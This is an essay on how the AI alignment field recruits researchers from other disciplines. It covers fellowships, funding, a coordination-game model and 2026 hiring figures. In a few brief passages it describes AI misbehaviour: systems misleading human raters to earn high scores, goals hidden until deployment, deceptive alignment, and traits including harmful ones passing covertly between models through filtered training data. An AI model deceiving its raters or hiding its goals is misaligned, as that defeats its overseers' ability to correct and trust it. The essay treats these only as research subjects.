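# How AI alignment recruits researchers from other fields: people, positions and the pace of growth

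## How people and positions depend on each other in a new research field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as people's ratings of its answers, and a capable enough system can earn high ratings by misleading the raters. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is that, even with a perfect measure, a system that behaves well in training may have acquired some other goal that only becomes apparent in use.

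Alignment is one part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes evaluation (testing what AI systems can do and how they behave), security and governance. Most headcounts cover the wider field, which is small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts it at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reckoned that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

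Many people in AI alignment want the field to grow. They call the deliberate work of adding people, positions and institutions "field-building", or sometimes "capacity-building". They disagree about where to begin, because people and positions each seem to require the other first.

### Why alignment researchers come from other fields

People who finished a doctorate before about 2015 had almost nowhere to train in alignment, so the early entrants chose another discipline and brought questions about alignment into it. David Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes how in 2012 he was considering graduate school in computer science, mathematics, economics, psychology, sociology, philosophy or physics. He chose deep learning because of an online course on neural networks, and started a master's degree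 in it at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it, and he found that most had not really thought about it.

Alignment also draws researchers from adjacent fields, meaning disciplines whose methods carry over to alignment, and the list of useful fields has changed over time. In the 2000s, according to Burden et al., researchers reasoned about future AI systems with decision theory and Bayesian probability, which suited mathematicians and philosophers. After 2012, neural networks began to succeed at one task after another and much of the work became experimental, so machine learning researchers had the most relevant training. Social and political scientists came in later, as AI governance grew into a specialism. Neuroscience is a more speculative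 case. *Reshaping the AI Industry* proposes recruiting neuroscientists for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and suggests that they would need little retraining.

### Who employs them

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own alignment teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also do research. At universities the employer is usually a single professor's group or a small centre, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Several governments now run institutes, and the best known is the UK's AI Security Institute. In late 2025 MATS, an organisation that places newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders from all these kinds of employer, as well as from think tanks and for-profit safety companies.

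Most of these employers are tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 70 employers of technical safety researchers, and more than three quarters of the entries have ten people or fewer. The figures are rough estimates, based largely on the organisations' websites, and readers objected that the list misses many academics. A bad hire, or a post that stays empty for a year, does far more harm to an employer with six staff than to a large university department.

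Before 2015, there was hardly anywhere to apply for a job in AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early period. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and FHI still did almost all the work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. FHI did little technical research, and MIRI followed a fairly narrow agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, so a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on alignment in those years had no obvious employer.

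Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the rise of deep learning then brought money and attention to the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave grants for small academic projects, and AI companies started hiring. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit safety programme, though a programme could be just a fraction of one person's time. AI Impacts estimated that Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person's full working time) and that OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5 each. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest group. Anthropic and many independent nonprofits followed from 2021, government institutes from 2023, and several specialised startups around 2024. Of the 70 technical employers in the 2025 survey, five were founded before 2015 and 54 in 2021 or later. Some of the early hiring only moved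 researchers between employers. In 2016 several key researchers left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending considerably but, AI Impacts suspected, raised output by less.

### Why each side waits

A dedicated position is a paid job whose main duty is alignment or AI safety research, as opposed to a short fellowship or a grant. A physicist who wants to move into alignment needs months of retraining at least, and during that time publishes less physics and becomes less competitive for physics jobs. The move may well be worth it if a dedicated position is available afterwards, but otherwise the physicist has given up a good deal for little in return.

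To create a position, a funder such as a foundation, a university or a company's research director must set money aside, find someone to run the search, and often promise several years of support. If a capable person applies, the money is well spent. Otherwise the post stays empty or goes to someone who cannot do the work. Both have happened in milder forms. AI Impacts warned in 2017 that slow hiring might keep several new research centres from spending the large grants they had won. Nearly a decade later, 80,000 Hours describes employers struggling to fill jobs that attract hundreds of applicants.

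The researcher waits because there are few positions, and the funder waits because there are few qualified people. Each is acting sensibly given what the other does, so the situation can last even if both would prefer to change it. Economists study this kind of problem as a coordination game, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to move into AI alignment and a funder is deciding whether to create a position there, each without knowing what the other will do. If both do, each gains 3. A researcher who moves when there is no position loses 2, and a funder who creates a position that the researcher doesn't take loses 1. Whoever does nothing gets 0. The table lists the researcher's result first.

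| | Funder creates a position | Funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher moves | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Researcher stays | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither player would do better by changing course alone. Both acting is stable because either player who backs out drops from 3 to 0. Both waiting is also stable, because a researcher who moves alone drops from 0 to −2 and a funder who acts alone drops from 0 to −1. The other two outcomes are unstable. For instance, if a position exists but the researcher hasn't moved, the researcher could gain 3 by moving and the funder could gain 1 by closing the position. The pair can therefore settle at 3 each or at 0 each, and if they settle at 0, the payoffs alone give neither player a reason to act first.

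What matters is how likely each thinks it is that the other will act. Let *p* be the researcher's estimate of the chance that a position will exist. Moving is worth 3 with probability *p* and −2 otherwise, so the researcher moves if

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 2/5 = 0.4.

Let *q* be the funder's estimate of the chance that a good candidate will turn up. The funder creates the position if

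3*q* − 1(1 − *q*) > 0, which means *q* > 1/4 = 0.25.

In both cases the threshold is the loss from acting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. The researcher's threshold is higher than the funder's only because the researcher has more to lose in this example.

If a stipend cut the researcher's loss from 2 to 0.5, the condition would become 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0, and the threshold would fall to 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. With the loss left at 2, the gain would have to rise from 3 to 12 to have the same effect. In this game, at least, reducing the loss from failure is a much more efficient way to get cautious researchers to move than increasing the gain from success.

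The stipend can also protect the funder from a loss. Suppose each side puts the chance of the other acting at 0.3. That is above the funder's threshold but below the researcher's, so without the stipend the funder creates a position, nobody comes, and the funder loses 1. With the stipend, 0.3 is above both thresholds, so the researcher moves too and both end up with 3. If the sponsor paid only researchers whose move had failed, it would pay nothing in this case, much as a deposit guarantee costs little when it prevents a bank run. Real stipends usually go out in advance, so they cost more.

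A funder usually cannot tell whether a newcomer will be any good at alignment research until the newcomer has spent some time doing it, and the newcomer is reluctant to spend that time without some prospect of a job. The coordination problem between them therefore persists in practice, although a single researcher and a single funder could solve it by signing a contract.

### What the game leaves out

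The game's largest omission is probably differences in ability. Its one researcher is either available or not, while real applicants vary enormously. 80,000 Hours reports that only a small fraction of applicants typically have what employers want, that those few tend to hold several offers, and that the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often significant. The value of *p* therefore differs between researchers. Someone with an outstanding record may face a *p* close to 1 and need no help. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a job has an expected result of about −1.95 from moving, which the stipend only improves to about −0.47, so staying put is the right choice either way. For employers, *q* is the chance of finding a *good* candidate, and doubling the number of applicants may hardly change it.

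The game also leaves out mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise newcomers. Without a mentor, a new position may produce little for either side. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety has many people early in their careers but few seasoned managers, and experienced staff sometimes end up managing out of necessity. So the payoff of 3 is likely to shrink if many people move at once, because each of them gets less of a mentor's time. The supply of mentors can grow only as fast as newcomers gain experience and stay in the field.

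Some people can change their topic without changing their job. A tenured professor of computer science who turns to alignment keeps the same salary and office, so the loss from acting alone is close to 0, and so is the threshold. Uncertainty about what to do may hold such people back. Anthropic's alignment team writes that it often meets AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but do not know what technical work they could do now that developers would find useful later. Surveys of dedicated organisations also tend to overlook researchers who switch topics within an existing job. One academic in technical safety made that complaint about the 2025 survey, and its author largely agreed.

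In the game, a position is also permanent once created. OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team lasted less than a year before its two leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded it, and that the company never gave it the resources it had promised. FHI, one of the two original employers, closed in 2024. A researcher who knows this history may want more than an advertised vacancy before giving up a secure career, so *p* ought to represent the chance of a job that lasts.

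Another gap in the game has the opposite effect. The game fixes who is the researcher and who is the funder, but people who enter early sometimes become employers. Krueger went into deep learning when hardly anyone there took his concern seriously, and colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy when he first raised it. The 2025 survey lists a safety group under his name with about 15 people. In the game's terms, he moved with *p* close to 0, and some of the positions that others later filled exist because he did. It would be a mistake to plan around such people, since few will accept those odds, but one who does can improve the chances of a dozen others.

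Finally, the payoffs measure only what the two players gain, not the quality of the research or its effect on everyone else. 80,000 Hours, which strongly supports field-building, acknowledges that some critics think AI safety work has done more harm than good so far, for instance by speeding up AI progress. If those critics are right, a researcher and a funder can each receive a payoff of 3 while leaving the rest of the world worse off.

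### Four views and three questions

The main proposals for what to do about this differ in which part of the game they try to change.

- Those who would train people first want summer schools, workshops and fellowships (paid, fixed-term research placements under a mentor, usually two to six months long) to make it cheap to try alignment research, and expect funders to create positions once they can see good people without one.
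- Those who would create positions first think that experienced researchers will not leave secure careers for a short placement, and want funders to offer lasting jobs and let the candidates follow.
- Those who would bring the problem to established fields want researchers to work on alignment from the jobs they already hold, and some of them think this is happening on a large scale, as the title of Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) suggests.
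- Those who would not speed up recruitment doubt that more people means more progress, because newcomers tend to gravitate towards easy problems and away from hard ones, as John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024).

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is what a researcher gives up by changing fields. If the loss is a few months' income, a stipend can cover it, and training people before creating positions looks sensible. If it is the standing they built over a career, they will move only for a secure position, or will need an arrangement that lets them stay in their old field. The second is whether summer schools, workshops and fellowships change careers. Their graduates often go on to work in AI safety, but some would have done so anyway, so a programme's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without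 it. The third is how fast a research field can grow before it runs out of mentors and its newcomers settle for whatever problems are easiest to start on.

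## The case for training people first: summer schools, workshops and fellowships

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues that many more people who already work on AI alignment should help others get started instead of doing research. Bergal works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, 80,000 Hours and many university groups and workshops. Bergal therefore knows these programmes unusually well, but also has a stake in their success.

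### The multiplier argument

According to the multiplier argument, a researcher with a little spare time can contribute more by bringing an equally talented friend into the field than by doing more research. If the friend stays for the rest of their career, the researcher's lifetime contribution almost doubles, less only the time spent on persuasion. Bergal calls this the naive case because it depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

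Some invented numbers show how much the premises matter. Say that a researcher gives up one year of research for field-building, that recruits then train for a year, and that everyone's work stays useful until *T* years from now. Each recruit contributes *T* − 2 years. If *n* is the expected number of equally able people who join and would not have joined otherwise, the year was well spent when

*n*(*T* − 2) > 1, which means *n* > 1/(*T* − 2).

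For a researcher with 40 years ahead, the threshold is 1/38, or about 0.026, so a field-builder with one chance in 30 of bringing in one equally productive researcher comes out ahead. If recruits are half as productive, the threshold doubles to about 0.05, which is still low. This is why the argument appeals to people who expect long careers and can hold even under quite pessimistic guesses about persuasion.

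The case for training people first is much weaker if AI systems will soon do the research themselves. With five useful years left, the threshold is 0.33 of an extra person, and with three it is one whole person. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Another commenter replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. In the example, though, training speed matters less than the number of useful years left, since cutting the training from a year to six months only lowers the five-year threshold from 0.33 to 0.29.

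The argument also leaves out what is lost when the friend changes careers. A different commenter asked why someone with a decade's experience in public health or in feeding the homeless should drop it for AI, and reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to do so. A reply mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who, it said, now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both can be right, but any estimate of the benefit should subtract the value of the work a recruit gives up, which may be large for an accomplished scientist.

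Most of Bergal's evidence concerns persuasion, and consists of surveys and personal accounts in which people credit such programmes with changing their careers. On the other premise, Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare field-building with research, but offers the intuition that many of the people whom organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could achieve more by founding or helping to shape a field-building organisation. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who can should strongly consider it. Shlegeris also said that Redwood and MATS had represented two different philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that MATS now looks "at the very least competitive", a view that carries some weight because he leads the organisation that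 took the other approach.

### Short events

Many people become interested in alignment through books and blogs but never act on that interest. Bergal speculates that events and programmes get people to seriously consider changing careers after years of following the subject abstractly online, especially when they attend in person with others at a similar stage. Bergal also thinks an event can do this without being exceptionally good, whereas most books and videos reach few people.

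Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, went to a small workshop near San Francisco in 2022 and expected to stay for three days. The workshop mostly gave him an introduction to someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine learning course at Redwood, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks, and the job turned into an internship. Nadeau calls the workshop "extremely random" and says it greatly accelerated his career.

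MIRI held some of the first events of this kind. From 2012 it invited mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops of about a week to work on problems in logic and probability that mathematicians would recognize as mathematics.

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague has a broader programme. Its sixth edition, held in July, offered four days of lectures, workshops and discussions to doctoral students, machine learning researchers outside academia and others who wanted to learn about alignment (Human-Aligned AI Summer School, 2026). The school focuses more on approaches to alignment than on the latest results. One series of sessions assessed each of the classical arguments for AI risk against a decade of evidence, and another covered what companies now do to a model after its initial training. The organisers assume that participants already understand current machine learning.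 In 2025 they made a particular effort to reach people who were new to alignment but had a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science.

Four days leave little time for research. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, instead puts newcomers into teams that work on a project for several months, now mostly online and part-time. In its tenth edition, one team wanted to understand the inside of a neural network and chose a well-formalised task for it because language seemed harder. They found early signs that the network was doing something like computing a derivative numerically. One member of a ten-person team split between the United States and Europe used a framework from linguistics to study how language models combine the parts of a sentence. These results are modest, but participants find out whether they like the work with a fairly small commitment.

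For mathematicians and physicists, the nearest successor to the MIRI workshops is Iliad. ILIAD's *Announcing* invited 150 to 200 people to Berkeley for five days in August 2026, with free tickets and help with travel for those who needed it. Participants propose and lead the sessions. The topics include singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn, and computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an observer has to remember to predict a process. The organisation behind it, Iliad (2026), also runs a fellowship and a series of courses called Intensives, and selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. A mathematician who has never trained a neural network can therefore be admitted for their mathematical ability, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

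### Bootcamps

A newcomer who has met the right people may still be unable to run experiments on neural networks. A theoretical physicist, for example, may know more mathematics than the job requires but not know how to train a model or inspect its internal activity.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches those skills in London in four to five weeks. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so anyone can work through it at home for free. A place on the course adds teachers, colleagues and a month without other duties.

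Redwood used to run bootcamps as well. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, attended one on interpretability as a Harvard student and then applied for an internship at Redwood. He gives much of the credit to older students in Harvard's AI safety group, who kept prompting him to apply for things. A month of training probably helps more when the trainee knows someone who can suggest what to apply for next.

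### Mentored fellowships

Employers want to know whether a bootcamp graduate can do research as well as exercises. If a fellowship goes well, the graduate leaves with a paper, or most of one, and a reference from someone employers trust. The mentor has watched them choose a problem, get stuck and decide what to do next, and so can tell employers things they couldn't learn from an interview.

Larkin's directory of November 2026 gives these terms for four of them:

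| Fellowship | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing |
| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month, plus computing |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | A stipend, plus meals, transport and research expenses |

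MATS is the largest of these programmes. It reports that since late 2021 it has supported over 500 researchers, who have worked with more than 100 mentors and written over 160 papers (MATS, 2026). Its fellows share an office, meals and housing. Each has a mentor and a research manager, who checks in regularly, helps when a project stalls and may advise on careers or publication. In LASR Labs, small teams each take one project from conception to publication. Astra is meant for people moving into full-time safety work or founding an organisation, and does not require experience in AI safety.

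Anthropic runs its own fellowship, whose fellows have produced some well-known experiments. Anthropic describes one in which fellows had a "teacher" model that loved owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The same thing happened with harmful traits, even when the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only if teacher and student came from the same base model. The result matters because developers often train one model on another's output. This kind of problem also suits a fellowship because the idea is simple, each run is short, and the outcome is clear.

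PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, looks for researchers in fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Of the training programmes, it tries most directly to bring in knowledge from other disciplines. *Why I funded PIBBSS* highlights three fellows' projects: Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to interpret neural networks, Martín Soto's work on decision theory, and Gabriel Weil's proposal to use tort law to make AI companies liable for harm they might cause. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its third fellowship, in 2024, reports that the fellows were more senior than in earlier years and that their work was more sophisticated and complete. One mentor described a result as "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability, which is good for a summer's work by someone new to the subject, though a mentor on the programme is not an independent judge.

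### From a first workshop to a first paper

This example follows a hypothetical physicist through the real 2026 and 2027 calendar of summer schools, workshops and fellowships. She has a doctorate in statistical mechanics and knows Python but no machine learning.

1. In early August 2026 she attends the Iliad conference in Berkeley. She hears about computational mechanics, recognises much of the mathematics, and talks to two or three people who use it to study neural networks.
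2. Applications for the winter round of MATS close on 6 September, so she has a month to decide. The general application for an earlier round took one to two hours. Applicants who got further then faced reference checks, interviews, coding tests or sample tasks, depending on the mentor.
3. From 5 October to 6 November she is at ARENA, where she learns to build and train small neural networks. Had she waited to finish the course before applying to MATS, she would have missed the winter round.
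4. MATS begins on 19 January 2027. In the first weeks she and her mentor settle on a question. She might train a small network on sequences from a random process whose statistics she can calculate exactly, and check whether the network keeps track of what the theory says an ideal predictor would need. Her physics supplies the prediction, and ARENA has taught her how to test it.
5. She writes a research plan, runs the experiments, and presents a poster when the 12 weeks end in mid-April.
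6. She applies for the extension. MATS decides on the basis of the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster, and about three quarters of fellows continue.
7. Over the next six months she repeats the experiments on larger networks, deals with the objections people raised to the poster, and writes the paper.

If every application succeeds, she would finish around October 2027, about 14 months after the conference. The extension matters a great deal because 12 weeks is a short time to learn a field and publish in it. In an older MATS survey, over 60% of participants still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme.

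She may also need money between programmes. MATS pays a stipend of $15,000 for its 12 weeks, but if she left her job for ARENA, she has no income for the ten weeks between the end of that course and the start of MATS. Individual grants can cover such gaps. Marius Hobbhahn received one from the Long-Term Future Fund while he was a doctoral student. He had worried about whether the work was financially responsible and what it would do to a stable career, and he told Bergal that the grant meant there was "no excuse anymore". It also showed him that somebody thought he was good enough to fund.

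Real careers are less orderly, as Ryan Kidd's shows. During his physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, he helped run the university's effective altruism group, a student group for people who want to do the most good they can. He had worked on climate activism and then on models of nuclear winter, and turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. He took an online course on AI safety, applied unsuccessfully to FHI and another institute, and joined the MATS pilot. He met funders and leading researchers at a workshop in Berkeley. During the research phase he sent one of the organisers a document on improving the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

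Kidd, the physicist who went through the programme, ended up running it. By the multiplier argument this may well be the better outcome, since hundreds of researchers have gone through MATS since then. But when Bergal asked what had influenced him most, Kidd put the student group and the book first and the research phase last. The fellowship mattered, but he was already looking for a fellowship when he found this one.

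### Which topics the fellowships offer

The invented physicist was lucky to find a mentor who wanted her kind of physics, because applicants choose among the projects that mentors propose. The list of projects therefore largely determines which outside skills are useful. Garg spent months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and read a great many project descriptions while doing so. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams published by four programmes and labels each with its research themes. It covers MATS, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal (a nine-week fellowship in London) and SPAR (a remote mentorship programme).

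Garg treats each project as a bet by a senior researcher on what the next generation should learn. This is a useful way to read the lists, but a project also reflects what a mentor can supervise in a few months. A problem that needs three years of thought is unlikely to appear on the lists, however important it is. The number of projects on a theme also doesn't measure how many places are available, let alone how many jobs.

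One theme Garg discusses is mechanistic interpretability, which suits physicists as well as neuroscientists because both are used to measuring a complicated system and looking for simple structure in it. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* offers it alongside tests of whether a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, and experiments on AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm. The largest stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* includes control, security, the study of models' internals, and "model organisms", which are models to which researchers deliberately add a flaw so they can study it. Nearly all of this work requires people who can design an experiment and write the code for it.

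Pure mathematicians have fewer options. MATS also placed fellows with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, and Iliad runs programmes for mathematicians. A mathematician who does not get into one of these will probably have to become an experimentalist, and much of their training will then no longer be an advantage.

The lists of mentors and projects include work for some quite different professions. Pivotal's mentors include a legal scholar who designs tests of whether AI systems obey the law, and two specialists in biological risks. SPAR has offered a project on how courts and governments could use evidence about who engineered a pathogen, and another on where the world's AI chips are, which inspectors would need to know to verify an international agreement. A lawyer or biologist can start on such projects with little retraining. Much of this work is AI safety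 in the wider sense and not alignment, so a programme can recruit successfully from other disciplines and still add few people to alignment.

### Does training only fill a queue?

All of these programmes can train a physicist to do alignment research, but they don't create a job for her. If the number of dedicated positions stays the same, better training only increases competition for them. The selective full-time programmes are also hard to get into, admitting roughly 3–10% of applicants according to a guide that Larkin cites. An informal grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* ranks programmes by how ready an applicant should be, and puts MATS, Astra, PIBBSS and the Anthropic and Iliad fellowships all at the top level. A beginner may therefore go through several other programmes before qualifying for one of these.

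*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* was written by someone who had completed a highly selective fellowship for people not yet at university, and had the impression that the next stage would follow relatively easily. Its main point is that almost all entry programmes train researchers, although there is broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. On this view, the queue for positions is long because so many people are trained for the same kind of work.

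Supporters of training reply that some of the people in the queue go on to create jobs, and their standard example is Apollo Research. Its founder, Hobbhahn, was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and studied machine learning to work on AI safety. In early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He started Apollo to build them. In 2026 Bergal named Apollo among the larger organisations whose new hires might do more good in field-building instead.

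"Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," Hobbhahn told Bergal. The programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he found the first members of his team there. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to try even though it might well fail. But Hobbhahn had been preparing for this work for more than seven years and was well into a doctorate in machine learning. MATS seems to have turned him into a founder, which is valuable, but he was already a capable and committed researcher. The jobs at Apollo also depended on the philanthropic funders who supplied its starting capital.

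Apollo is one of several examples. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have helped to found organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all, including the interpretability groups Timaeus and Simplex. MATS has supported over 500 people, so that is about one new organisation or team for every 17. To employ everyone else who went through the programme, each would need roughly 15 posts for MATS alumni alone, but most employers in the field have ten people or fewer. Founders can considerably reduce the number of people waiting for jobs, but established employers still have to hire most of them. Some founders also mentor, as Hobbhahn now does at MATS, which helps because mentors are scarce.

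MATS has begun to train founders deliberately. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year and opened a track for people who want to start or run organisations. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* says that there are more promising ideas than people able to manage them, and that money is arriving faster than organisations can use it. If so, the queue for jobs exists largely because few people can build organisations to employ the researchers in it, and training five good managers would do more to shorten it than training another hundred researchers. MATS also offers up to 30 researchers a year a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. This is much closer to a job than a 12-week stipend is, but it is also temporary.

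## The case for creating positions first

People who favour creating positions first think the field already trains more people than it employs, so another summer school or fellowship mostly adds to the number of people waiting for jobs. They think the money should go to lasting jobs and to new organisations that can offer them.

### Hobbhahn's argument for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn made this case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he founded Apollo Research. Apollo had just begun a hiring round, and he thought the applicants from that round alone could staff a handful of new organisations. Many of these applicants could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did. He also saw MATS and Redwood's bootcamps reject people who seemed good enough to him.

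Hobbhahn guessed that capable people outnumbered places by somewhere between 2 and 20 to one. The lower figure covers those who could do something useful within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He had no solid method and admitted that he was biased as a founder. The range is wide because the size of the surplus depends mostly on how long an employer will wait for a newcomer to become useful. In most industries, he wrote, employers expect little from new staff for the first couple of months and regard the cost as an investment. AI safety organisations were able to hire only people who contributed from the first day, which he considered a bad sign for the field.

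People rejected by every employer could still apply for a grant and do research alone. Hobbhahn thought this suited few of them, since almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk. One commenter, who had a background in neuroscience and had led a team in industry, had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research while one organisation after another turned him down, and he was tired of having no colleagues. According to a later note on his comment, the post connected him with a good position, so at least one employer had wanted someone like him but had not found him through its usual hiring.

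Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" for groups of up to five people, worth $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including salaries, computing and office space. Funding 500 people would take 100 groups of five and $50–150 million. The upper figure is close to what Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025, so the sum is large but not absurd. He also thought little would be lost if a group closed. Its staff could apply elsewhere with more experience, and many of them would otherwise have done no safety work.

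Hobbhahn suspected that funders hadn't already done this because of a stand-off, in which they were waiting for good proposals while possible founders saw how little money was available and held back. This is the same coordination problem, with founders in place of researchers. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied with a more mundane explanation. Cotra was the only person there who mainly funded technical safety research, and did not have time to assess all the plausible proposals. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain or take a doctorate, because new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications.

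Grantmakers are still scarce. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety and leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to investigate them. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year, which helps, but 100 starter packages would still be a lot of work for a team that size.

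### Applicants, fellows and vacancies in 2026

*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, provides better numbers than Hobbhahn had. It tracks everyone who applied for the summer 2026 fellowship.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
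| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

These figures fit MATS's own announcement of a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest so far. They also fit the longer trend in acceptance rates, which Ryan Kidd of MATS gave as 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The 2026 rate is slightly higher than the 2025 rate, so the steep increase in competition seems to have come earlier.

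The table allows a rough check of Hobbhahn's guess. For each offer, mentors had ranked 1.5 people, and 6.4 had reached the final stage. As an estimate of the surplus, 1.5 is probably too low, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank ten. The 6.4 figure is probably too high, because the largest cut before the final stage relies on language models that score applicants' written materials and past experience, and mentors then did not rank most of the people who reached that stage. The range between these two figures overlaps with the lower part of Hobbhahn's.

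These are applicants for training, though, and the shortage of jobs afterwards looks worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The 2025 survey of the field put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, growing by 21% a year. Growth at that rate adds

0.21 × 600 = 126

places in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 graduating fellows. MATS alone offered fellowships to the same number of people in summer 2026.

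Few of the advertised vacancies are obviously meant for recent graduates. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings in the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Four (about 6%) were open to beginners, while 46% had a plainly senior title such as "Director" or "Head of". A job counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "junior", "intern" or "fellow", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience, so some of the four may be fellowships. Nearly half of the openings fell into neither group, and a recent graduate could perhaps get some of them. Only 11 of the 69 specified a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. The openings also include management and operations jobs, so the count is weaker evidence about research posts than it first appears.

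### How large the surplus really is

The ratio of 16 to 20 fellows per place is almost certainly too high. It counts only places created by growth and leaves out vacancies that open when someone leaves. It also treats each fellowship as a separate person looking for a job, but some fellows do two or three programmes in a row, some return to a doctorate or their previous job, and most MATS fellows stay on for a paid extension. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that "research" in such figures may include law and policy, in which case some fellows were never candidates for technical jobs. The count of 600 also misses people, especially at universities, and safety work inside large companies is hard to count from outside.

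The next table shows how much this matters, using invented but not outlandish corrections. Each row keeps the corrections above it.

| Assumption | Openings a year | Fellows looking | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 126 | 2,000–2,500 | 16–20 |
| A tenth of staff leave and employers replace them | 186 | 2,000–2,500 | 11–13 |
| Half of the fellows are not looking for a job | 186 | 1,000–1,250 | 5–7 |
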